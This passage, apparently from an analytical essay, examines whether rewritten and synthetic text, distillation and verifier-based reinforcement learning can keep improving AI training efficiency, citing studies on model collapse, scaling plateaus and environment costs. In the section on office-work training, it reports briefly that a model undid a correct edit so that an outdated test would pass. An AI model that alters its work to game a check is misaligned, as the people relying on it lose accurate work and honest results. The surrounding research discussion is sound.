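| Generator parameters | Niklaus and colleagues (average score) | DatologyAI (average accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | – |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 47.3% |
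| 3 billion | – | 48.8% |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | – |
| 8 billion | – | 49.2% |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | – |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | – |

The first series stops improving at about a billion parameters, and the second flattens after about 3 billion. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern at a larger size. A generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion generator for question-and-answer text and was worse for cleaned-up prose.

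A model's general ability doesn't predict how well it rewrites either. Of four generators that DatologyAI compared, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark scores and produced the best training text. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had trained on rewriting tasks. Only 68% of its mathematical texts contained a complete solution, while all of those from the similarly sized Qwen 3 did. But Qwen 3's texts were repetitive. In a larger sample, 7,619 of its 10,000 texts opened with the same word, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. Variety apparently mattered more than following the instruction exactly.

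A plateau makes sense for rewriting because the source document already contains the facts, so a larger model's extra knowledge is of little use. Once a model can restate a page accurately and in varied ways, it has most of the ability the task needs.

Still, the plateau could partly reflect easy tests. The models that learned from the rewritten text were small, with at most 6.2 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks don't require long reasoning. Mistakes in a generator's arithmetic might hardly matter on such tests but harm a large model learning advanced mathematics. DatologyAI warns that its plateau may not hold for more demanding benchmarks. The plateau also has small exceptions. With the more complicated REWIRE instruction, a generator with 4 billion parameters beat one with a billion by 0.9 points. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a model with 6.2 billion parameters, the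 best generator had 12 billion, though its lead of 0.2 points is within the noise.

Training a generator to rewrite web text helps more than making it larger. When Yu and Xiong trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters, web text alone gave an average score of 28.6. Adding rewrites from a prompted 70-billion-parameter generator raised the score to 29.0, while adding rewrites from their own trained 1-billion-parameter generator raised it to 29.7. But this kind of training may not have much room left to improve on the quality scale they used as a reward, since rewriting already raised the share of pages with the top score of 5 from 20% to 60%.

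### A bounded gain that is still arriving

Rewriting looks more like a second one-off gain than a recurring one because of the plateau. Models good enough to rewrite web text have existed for several years, and making them larger hardly improves the results. Further progress has to come from better instructions, mixtures and training of small generators. As with filtering, there must be a best way to rewrite a given pool, so the gains will level off as developers approach it.

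Cost is also unlikely to slow the process. Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. At the same speed, a developer could match DCLM's token count in about 115,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $300,000 at the rental prices Tramel quotes. Any large developer can afford to try every known format on the whole web, so the gain should arrive quickly and then stop.

The gains from each new rewriting method have not been shrinking, which is the best evidence against a quick end. In the Hugging Face comparison, the question-and-answer format from 2024 beat DCLM by 0.8 points, and the mathematical format from 2026 beat the question-and-answer format by another 0.7. The table format with SmolLM2 as the generator then reached 17.18, a further 1.9 points. DatologyAI's 2.7x gain over Nvidia's synthetic text came only eight months after Nvidia published that text. Most of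 this work used English web pages, so developers have yet to exhaust other languages, or books and papers.

DatologyAI found that the advantage of rewriting text in diverse formats over using RedPajama kept growing throughout a training run, while the gains from any single format levelled off. This is evidence that gains from rewriting can last through long runs, which gains from filtering often don't, but not that rewriting methods will keep improving from year to year.

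A one-time gain can still look like a recurring one if it grows with the length of the training run. In the curves that Kang and colleagues fitted, most mixtures with rewritten text have a lower loss floor than web text alone. As a web-only model approaches its floor, it needs more and more compute to match a model with a lower floor, so the compute multiplier from rewriting rises as runs grow. If this holds far beyond the sizes they tested, the multiplier could keep increasing for years after developers adopt rewriting, as happened with the Transformer.

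None of these studies gives the compute multiplier of the best rewriting over the best filtered text without rewriting, which is the number forecasters most need. Suppose it is 3 and developers achieved it over the three years from 2024 to 2026. Rewriting would then have added about 1.44x a year, close to the 1.51x a year from better web text between 2019 and 2025. The yearly gain from data would have looked steady even if filtering had stopped improving in 2024, and it would drop sharply once developers had found the best ways to rewrite.

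## Can models keep learning from data that earlier models wrote?

Using a larger model to rewrite existing text hardly improves the result, because the facts are already in the source page. A model that writes from scratch has to supply the facts itself, so a better model should write better text. If training on that text then produced a still better model, developers could keep repeating the gain without new human writing. A basic theorem of information theory seems to rule out this cycle.

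### The argument for a limit

The theorem concerns mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which is the number of bits that someone learns about *X* by seeing *Y*. Let *X* be the facts about the world, *D* the training data and *Z* the finished model. Training involves random choices, but these have nothing to do with the world, so the model depends on *X* only through *D*. The data-processing inequality then gives

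$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

Processing data can't add information about its source. A model and the text it writes therefore contain no more information about that source than the training data did. Prompts count as part of *D*, so a new fact that a person types into a prompt is information the person supplied.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a model that writes all the training text for its successor. The successor can know as much about the world as its predecessor or less, but never more. The limit rises only if something outside the loop, *T*, helps to produce or select the text:

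$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;T \mid D)$$

The last term is the information *T* carries about the world that is not in *D*. *T* could be a program that checks answers, or a stronger model. Without this information, a training loop can go wrong unnoticed. Li, Sun and Deng repeatedly trained a model to judge the same set of answers, using its own earlier verdicts as training data. The model grew stricter every round and eventually rejected nearly everything, although each round's criticisms looked reasonable.

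*The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT-as-scientist* (Listgarten, 2023) argues that anyone who proposes to train on AI-generated data should be able to explain where the new information comes from. Sometimes they can. For example, adding rotated copies of protein structures to a training set can help a model because the copies reflect human knowledge that rotating a protein doesn't change it.

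### Why text without new facts can still help

The inequality limits what a model can learn. A compute multiplier measures how much less compute the model needs to learn it, and either can change without the other.

Models trained on "Ada Brook is the mayor of Exton" often can't answer "Who is the mayor of Exton?", because they learn such facts in one direction only. Suppose only one web page in 20 puts the office first ("The mayor of Exton is Ada Brook"). A model would have to train on 20,000 pages to see 1,000 facts in that order. Instead, an earlier model could reverse the sentences in 1,000 ordinary pages, which is easy with the page in its prompt, and the new model could train on the results. The rewritten pages add no facts, but training on them takes a twentieth of the compute, a compute multiplier of 20. If the earlier model is as large as the new one, writing a page takes about a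 third as much compute as training on it, which lowers the multiplier to 15. These gains end once the earlier model has reversed every useful sentence.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures information relative to a learner that has seen only limited data, and proves that the data-processing inequality does not hold for this measure. Processing can therefore make data more informative to that learner, even though a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from it.

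Models can also store only a small fraction of the text they train on, which leaves plenty of room to improve what they store. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models entirely on synthetic text, cites an estimate that Transformers can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters could therefore store about 4.5 gigabytes, while 10 trillion tokens of text take up roughly 40 terabytes. The paper also cites experiments in which mixing seven parts junk with one part useful text cut a model's capacity for the useful knowledge by a factor of 20. Text that helps a model store the right things could therefore be very useful, even if all of it came from the original pool.

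Models also don't use everything they have stored. According to *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), a model's best answers are often the ones it is most certain of, but finding them can take a lot of computation. Training the next model on those answers lets it produce them without the search. This kind of gain ends when a single attempt is as good as a long search.

*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) shows a similar levelling-off in a simpler setting, where a generator learned from measurements and then produced more of them. The extra samples reduced random error in estimates based on them, but couldn't remove the generator's own errors.

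### Textbooks written by models

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write simple, coherent English from it. The same year, Microsoft applied the idea to general knowledge with Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. Hugging Face reproduced the method in 2024 with an open dataset called Cosmopedia.

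Later Phi models brought back selected web text. *It's All Training* attributes this to the earlier models' reliance on a single template, the textbook, which made their training data too uniform.

Kang and colleagues tested such data alongside rewritten text in their study of over 1,000 models. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write short textbook chapters, often with exercises, on topics taken from Common Crawl pages. Models trained only on the textbooks ended with a notably higher loss than models trained on unfiltered web pages. A mixture with two thirds textbooks also did worse than web text, but one with one third textbooks did better after about 20 billion tokens. Its advantage seemed to shrink as models grew. The test text excluded mathematics and code, where textbooks might help most, so these results may understate the textbooks' value.

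The most ambitious recent attempt did better by having models write from real sources. *It's All Training* describes SYNTH, a dataset that the French company Pleias built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Models turned passages from the articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, following instructions that varied the type of question, the kind of user and the style. The developers then trained three models with about 600 million parameters that differed only in their pretraining data. The one trained on SYNTH beat the ones trained on English Wikipedia and on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

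This is a large gain from a tiny set of sources, but two things limit what it implies for frontier models. The developers had trained the generators on examples from a frontier model, so some of the skill came from outside the 58,698 articles. The SYNTH models also fell well behind similar open models on benchmarks that test broad knowledge of the web. The data-processing inequality predicts this gap, since a generator working from a small encyclopedia can't supply facts that neither of them contains.

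### Model collapse

Training on model-written text can also make a model worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied a loop in which each model trains on text written by the previous one (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024). Over many rounds, the models first lose rare kinds of text and eventually produce text that hardly resembles the original. They called this model collapse.

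The main cause is sampling. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 in the original data mentions some rare bird, and each generation writes 10,000 sentences. Even if a model copies the original distribution perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of its sentences mention the bird, because (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37. The next model and its successors then never learn about the bird. In the simplest version of the loop, this continues until every sentence is the same. Real models also add errors, because they can't represent the data perfectly and the training procedure doesn't find the best possible fit.

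Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. The first model had a mean perplexity of 34 (lower is better). When they kept none of the original data, later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. Later models got only slightly worse when a random 10% of the original data was kept in each round.

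The result depends heavily on model-written text *replacing* human text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by training models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories. In each round, the latest model wrote as much new text as the original dataset contained. The loss on held-out stories rose from round to round when the new text replaced the old, but stayed the same or fell when they added it to all the earlier text. More text alone doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on a fully synthetic dataset that grew at the same pace still got worse, though more slowly.

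They also proved a version of this for linear models. If data are replaced, the error that comes from noise grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first, because the noise averages out over a larger and larger dataset. The total is then at most

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

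times the first generation's error, however long the loop runs.

This prevents collapse, but it doesn't make training on model-written data a source of progress. It only limits how much worse the models can get, and all the knowledge in these experiments still came from the first dataset.

### The debate since then

Part of the later disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject. In one study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

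Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic versions of collapse need unrealistic conditions, since developers don't delete the web's existing text after training a model. Even in the simplest model of the loop, the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of its variety. For the amount of text on the web, that would be trillions of rounds. They expect some rare data to disappear but can't say how much or how fast.

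Pessimists rely on a stricter standard, that a model must keep improving as it gets more data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that, in a simplified setting, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop this improvement. Evidence from large experiments is mixed. Kang and colleagues saw no such damage from rewritten text but thought their results with textbooks fitted the pattern.

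Work from 2026 has mostly narrowed down the conditions under which training on model-written data causes collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that a model is at risk if it depends, even indirectly, on a source with no stable data behind it, but that a model trained only on synthetic text can be safe if the generator had stable sources. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, conclude that collapse is inevitable without real data and that otherwise the synthetic share must stay below a limit that depends on the task. They also warn against settings that make a generator prefer its most likely words, since these remove rare material faster. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) suggests that models repeatedly trained on model output may need fresh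 real data in every round to avoid collapse in the long run.

These results don't settle what would happen at frontier scale. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) ran chains of seven generations on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and left open whether the patterns hold for larger models. But companies already keep their archives of human text and mix synthetic text into them, as the optimistic results suggest they should, so collapse looks avoidable. The harder question is whether such a mixture can make a model better than its own data would otherwise allow.

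### Learning from links between documents

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, tested this with no stronger model to write the text. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so a model gets no direct training on how a research paper relates to a program that implements it. Their method tries to capture these links in three steps:

1. Search the training data for pairs of similar documents.
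2. Take a model already pretrained on that data and train it further to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. Give this model documents from the training data, have it write a related document for each, and train a new model on the real and synthetic text together.

They compared three models at each scale, all trained on the same number of tokens. The first trained repeatedly on a limited set of real text, the second on that text plus the synthetic documents, and the third on far more fresh text, as if there were no shortage. The table shows average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks.

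| Training run | Real text available | Repetition only | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from fresh text | Synthetic gain as share of fresh gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens | 47.66% | +2.32 | +5.54 | 42% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion tokens | 55.35% | +0.84 | +1.73 | 48% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion tokens | 58.29% | +1.32 | +2.26 | 58% |

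Models can therefore get more out of a fixed pool of text by writing about it. The benefit is smaller for general text prediction. In the two larger runs, synthetic text improved perplexity on held-out web pages only about 17% and 29% as much as fresh text did.

The synthetic documents were new texts rather than paraphrases. Given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines in one case and a promotional review in another. The review called one café "a stand-out", although the original post had complained about its baristas. In the smallest run, 15.1% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real ones. The rate fell to 6.5% with the 6-billion-parameter model.

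Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to a weakness of the Transformer, the same one as in the mayor example. A design that connected related documents by itself would gain nothing from this method. So the method corrects for poor learning, and the gain should end once the model has learned the links in the pool. The researchers ran only one round, so we don't know whether a second would add anything.

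The comparison also matches only the tokens used in the final run. It leaves out the compute for pretraining the model that wrote the documents, training it on pairs, and generating up to 250 billion tokens. Counting all this, the method could easily take more than twice the compute of simple repetition. That can still be worth it for a developer who is short of text but not of compute, though it means the accuracy gains don't translate directly into a compute multiplier. (The method also had a little outside help, since a small model from Alibaba decided which documents were similar.)

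### Followers have a teacher

Distillation avoids the limit because the teacher is an outside source of information. In the second inequality above, *T* is now a stronger model, trained on more or better data, that has learned things the student's own data don't contain. The savings can be large. The multiplier for DistilBERT, an early distilled model, was more than 30.

Yang and colleagues report that text from a teacher model can be as much as seven times as effective as real text, but that the student's improvement soon levels off near the teacher's own performance. A company behind the frontier can therefore get a new gain of this kind each time a stronger model comes out. The company with the strongest model has no stronger teacher, but it can let its best model spend much longer on each answer and train the successor on the results. This is closer to the self-training loop than to distillation.

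This matters because many estimates of software progress measure how fast others catch up. In what the Epoch AI essay calls the "lines on a graph" approach, researchers choose a benchmark score, list the models that reached it with less training compute than any before, and measure how fast the compute needed falls. For models released between 2023 and 2025, such estimates centre on about 16x to 60x a year, but they vary enormously, and one score level gave a rate of 30,000x a year.

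The compute needed to reach a given score can fall quickly even if the leader's methods never improve. Suppose the leading company increases its training compute 5x every year and keeps the same recipe. In the first year it uses 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score. A year later, a follower distils that model and reaches the same score with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. By then the leader has trained a new model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whose score the follower will match a year later with 1.5 × 10²⁴. The compute needed to reach each score falls about 33x in a year. But the leader has made no software progress, so its effective compute grows only as fast as its training compute.

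Besides distillation, comparisons can be distorted when the first model to reach a score comes from a company that used a lot of compute inefficiently. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in one dataset to pass a certain score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with an estimated fraction of the compute. No discovery made in that week explains a difference that large. The estimates also generally count only pretraining compute, so they leave out the compute a model uses when it reasons at length before answering.

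The yearly fall in the price of AI also measures how fast followers catch up with leaders, because it tracks the lowest price at which any model reaches a fixed score. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score, then more slowly. We would expect this pattern if followers quickly copy what leaders have shown to be possible and then have to find their own savings.

Catch-up rates are some evidence about progress at the frontier, since a leader can also use a better filter or model design that a follower discovers. But companies rarely disclose what their models trained on, so it is hard to separate such discoveries from the effects of distillation. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. It used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU. By then OpenAI had far stronger models that could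 have helped write the training data for gpt-oss-20b.

For the frontier, the relevant comparison is between this year's best model and what last year's recipe would have achieved with this year's compute. A company could make this comparison directly by using the old recipe to train a full-size model, but it would have to pay for a frontier-scale training run to get a model it expects to be worse.

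## Can automatically checked tasks keep supplying better data?

The company with the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, but it can still find out which of its own model's answers are right. A software test or a proof checker gives verdicts that the model couldn't reliably have given itself, and RL uses those verdicts to decide what the model should do more often. The gains so far have been large. According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all start from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. (This is Dylan Patel of the newsletter SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.)

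### One training step

RL takes place in an environment, a simulated workspace with tasks and a verifier. In January 2026, Barber and Denain described the trade in these environments for Epoch AI's newsletter, after interviewing 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build them. One common kind is a copy of a software project at a moment when some of its tests fail. A training step works like this:

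1. The training program gives the model a task, such as fixing the bug behind the failing tests, and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands.
2. The model attempts the task many times, say 64, each time from a fresh copy. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. The verifier runs the tests on each result. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
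4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If 3 of the 64 attempts pass, the average is about 0.05, so a passing attempt scores +0.95 and a failing one −0.05.
5. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of each attempt more or less likely, in proportion to its score.

If all the attempts pass or all of them fail, every score in step 4 is zero and the model learns nothing. A task is useful only while the model solves it some of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested moving on to harder tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

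### Where the new information comes from

Suppose a model solves some task 5% of the time. In 64 attempts, it produces 3.2 correct solutions on average, and at least one 96% of the time. A perfect verifier can pick out the correct solutions and discard the rest. The model wrote the solutions, but the information about which ones were correct came from the verifier, which is the outside source *T* in the inequality that limits self-training. Developers can also save these solutions and train on them as ordinary text.

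Selection of this kind can produce better solutions than people would write, because checking is often much easier than solving. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built the 400 environments in *RLVE* partly on this principle. For Sudoku, a program fills in a valid grid and blanks out some cells. It can then check an answer by confirming that no number repeats in a row, column or box, without being able to solve the puzzle. For calculus, the program picks a function and differentiates it, and the model has to recover the original.

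However, a verifier can't select a solution that the model never produces. At a success rate of 0.1%, a developer needs about 1,000 attempts for each solution. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how far RL extends what a model can do by sampling 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a 14-billion-parameter model, before and after RL on mathematics. After training, the model used fewer distinct strategies per question (2.66 instead of 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that was missing from the 16 earlier ones. The original model may also have been able to use those strategies, but too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

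On most of the benchmarks, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but solved fewer problems when each had 1,024 attempts. The exception was a planning task that the original model almost always failed. Training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. RL seems mostly to turn occasional successes into regular ones. That is very valuable, but it means that part of the gain comes from abilities the pretrained model already had, and that part can be collected only once.

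### More compute on the same tasks

With a fixed set of tasks, the gains from RL level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure this, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 mathematics problems. They tested the model on held-out problems from the same collection. Its pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

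$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling and *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain. For the paper's best recipe, *B* was about 2, so doubling compute from *C*<sub>mid</sub> takes the model from 50% to 80% of the possible gain, another doubling takes it to 94%, and a third to 98%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the paper's longest run closely matched the results over the next 50,000.

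The ceiling depends on the model and the learning method as well as the tasks. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the estimated ceiling from a 52% to a 61% pass rate. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute.

Some runs have not shown a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues report that Meta found training scores for its Muse Spark model rising in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps. In their own experiments, the scores of a model trained on mathematics alone stayed close to such a line when they extended the run from 200 to 350 steps, while the scores of one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so any such line must eventually bend. The straight stretches are probably the middle of an S-curve.

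Adding more problems of the same kind doesn't seem to help much either. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of mathematics training constant and varied how often each problem was repeated. Training on a small set 25 times worked about as well as using new problems throughout, but at 100 repetitions the model overfitted. Developers can therefore get more training from the same tasks, but not for long, since OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

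### New kinds of task

The most direct comparison of new tasks with more compute comes from Zeng and colleagues. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small open model whose developers had trained it for over 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems, until it stopped improving. They compared two ways of continuing:

| Further training | GPU-hours | Average gain on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The same 136,000 problems | 3,600 | +0.49 points |
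| 400 new environments | 1,100 | +3.37 points |

The new environments gave about 22 times as much improvement per GPU-hour. Some of that came from their adjustable difficulty. The sorting environment, for example, makes the lists longer whenever the model gets 90% of the current ones right, so the task doesn't become too easy.

Zeng and colleagues also trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Scores improved with each increase in the number of environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the benefit came from the variety of environments.

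The gains from adding more varied environments shrink, however. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, trained models on up to 1,978 environments in which a model uses software tools to search and change databases. The average score on four groups of tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments, and each further addition helped less. Training began with 40,000 examples from a stronger ByteDance model, so part of the jump from zero environments is probably distillation. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports the same flattening between 50 and 85 environments.

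Adding more varied tasks sometimes hurts performance. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments in which a model has to act on images. Performance fluctuated as they spread a fixed compute budget over more of them. A model trained on a mixture did 10.7% worse than models trained on one environment each, but the gap was only 1.3% when the researchers replaced the images with text. Training on 30 environments, chosen to cover all the main skills without pushing the model's parameters in opposite directions, could beat training on all 200.

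### Do the gains carry over to other work?

The evidence suggests that practice on one kind of task partly carries over to others. If it carried over fully, developers would need few environments and might soon exhaust the benefit, whereas if it didn't carry over at all, they would need an environment for every skill.

Training on mathematics transfers poorly to other tasks. Tan and colleagues found consistent gains on unseen mathematics, marginal gains on code and science, and losses on logic puzzles for their larger models. Cheng and colleagues gave identical mathematics training to a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Gemma model from Google, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others.

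Long tasks that resemble real work may do better. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets and web research but no programming. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The researchers, who work at Surge AI, think the model learned general habits, such as keeping the original goal in mind and checking results. In one task, the original model correctly preserved certain characters in a file, then undid this to pass an outdated test. The trained model recognised that the test was outdated.

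*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), from the same group, reports gains on all six outside benchmarks after a single pass through 1,700 expert-written coding tasks. Surge sells such tasks, so it benefits from these findings. But *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), also by Surge researchers, acknowledges that explicit training to put in more effort could explain some of the changes, and that the remaining changes don't prove a broad mechanism of transfer.

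If the model learned general habits, the gain is also likely to be one-off, because a model that already checks its work will gain less from another 363 office tasks.

### How companies get environments and what they pay

Developers can make coding tasks from the public record of past software work. DeepSeek, for example, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A model works out how to install each project, and the pipeline keeps a change only if at least one test fails before it, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing else breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the starting pool, so the method is another kind of filtering with a limited supply. A second method gets around this limit by having a model or a program insert bugs into working code.

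Office work has no such archive, so companies build copies of software such as spreadsheet programs, shopping sites and messaging apps. Kourabi and Patel say that a website copy usually costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds and reuses them for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack. Each copy can be used for hundreds of tasks.

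Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, though in rare cases one costs $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive use costs four to five times as much. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Even $1 billion is small next to the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

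The interviewees said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. They did not see money as the main obstacle. One founder said that the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue.

### Mechanize's calculation

Three founders of Mechanize, a startup that builds such environments, argue that AI companies should pay a lot for each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the cost of the compute that a company uses to train on one task:

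- An attempt at a long task will soon take about 500,000 tokens.
- At $15 per million tokens, the public price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, an attempt costs $7.50.
- With 64 attempts, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a task costs $480 per training run.
- If the company uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400.

A company that buys a $100 task to save money might therefore waste $2,400 of compute on a vague instruction or a faulty verifier. Erdil and colleagues conclude that spending on tasks should rise roughly in line with the compute spent on each one. In August 2025, they expected companies to pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, Barber and Denain gave a price range that was well above $100 but mostly below that forecast.

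The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs favor the conclusion, and the authors sell expensive tasks. Companies pay less for their own compute than customers pay for tokens, and many tasks are much shorter than the argument assumes. If compute costs a third of the public price and an attempt takes 100,000 tokens, which was typical of frontier tasks when they wrote, the total for five runs is $160. The argument also assumes that a higher price buys a better task, but it shows only that bad tasks are expensive, not that good ones have to be.

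If Erdil and colleagues are right, hand-made tasks become a less reliable source of recurring gains. They cite an estimate that attempts become five times as long every year. If the price of a task rose at the same rate, a company that tripled its budget every year could buy 40% fewer tasks each year.

### Environments that models build

Models can build environments cheaply. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce 1,040 environments for $80, or about eight cents each. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents 1,000 environments, and *EnvScaler* (2026) presents 191.

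In Dong and colleagues' system, for example, a model gathers material on a topic, builds a database and writes tools for using it. It then writes a task, a program that solves the task and a second program that checks answers. Another agent tries each task five times, and the system keeps the task only if at least two attempts succeed. This removes broken tasks, but also any that are too hard for that agent. People who make tasks by hand can keep a task that every model fails, as long as another expert can solve it.

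It is unclear whether generated environments are as good as hand-made ones. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues tried having frontier models build their environments but gave up because the instructions were ambiguous, the problems lacked variety and the verifiers were fragile. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many buggy website copies that people produce with AI. Models have improved since, but a fair test would be to train one copy of a model on generated environments and another on the same number of hand-made ones. Dong and colleagues instead mostly compared their environments with other generated collections. Theirs did better, while the model trained with EnvScaler's environments did worse on some software tests than the model it started from.

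These projects also train small models, which can still learn much that frontier models already know. Dong and colleagues' best model scored 13.3% on MCP-Mark, a test of using software tools, compared with 53.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Results on the generator's own tasks are even weaker evidence. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports steady gains as the number of generated apps rose from 240 to 969, but the researchers measured them on generated test tasks.

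Combining environments may extend the supply further, since a hundred applications can form 4,950 pairs. *CompoWorld* (2026) compares training on 1,000 worked examples from single environments with training on 1,000 from combinations of the same number of environments. The combined examples raised the score on one automation benchmark to 33.3%, against 12.8% for the single ones. This was ordinary training on examples, not RL, but it suggests developers can get more out of the environments they have.

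### Problems that models set for themselves

A more ambitious idea is to have one copy of a model write problems for another copy to solve, and to reward the writer for problems at the edge of the solver's ability. Programs such as AlphaZero learned board games by playing against themselves, and in principle nothing limits how far self-play can take a model. So far, language models have not kept improving this way for long. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) explains that existing methods reward the writer based only on how often the solver succeeds. The writer learns to make problems hard by complicating them artificially, and the solver stops improving because these problems teach it nothing useful.

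The variety of problems also runs out, though differences in wording can hide this. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that the model writing the problems returns to types from earlier rounds, and that differently worded problems often need the same reasoning. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several projects whose gains stalled or reversed after many rounds.

Dong and colleagues found that an outside check on each round of training helped but did not keep the gains constant. Their system tested the trained model on new tasks, found its weak points, wrote more tasks targeting them and trained the model again. The first round raised their larger model's scores on three benchmarks by an average of 4.2 points, and the second by 1.5. The same process gave the EnvScaler model gains of 2.7 points and then 1.2. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

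### When the verifier is wrong

Real verifiers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on the problem, distinguishes the false positive rate ρ⁺, the share of wrong answers that pass, from the false negative rate ρ⁻, the share of right answers that fail. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is the signal the model learns from:

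$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

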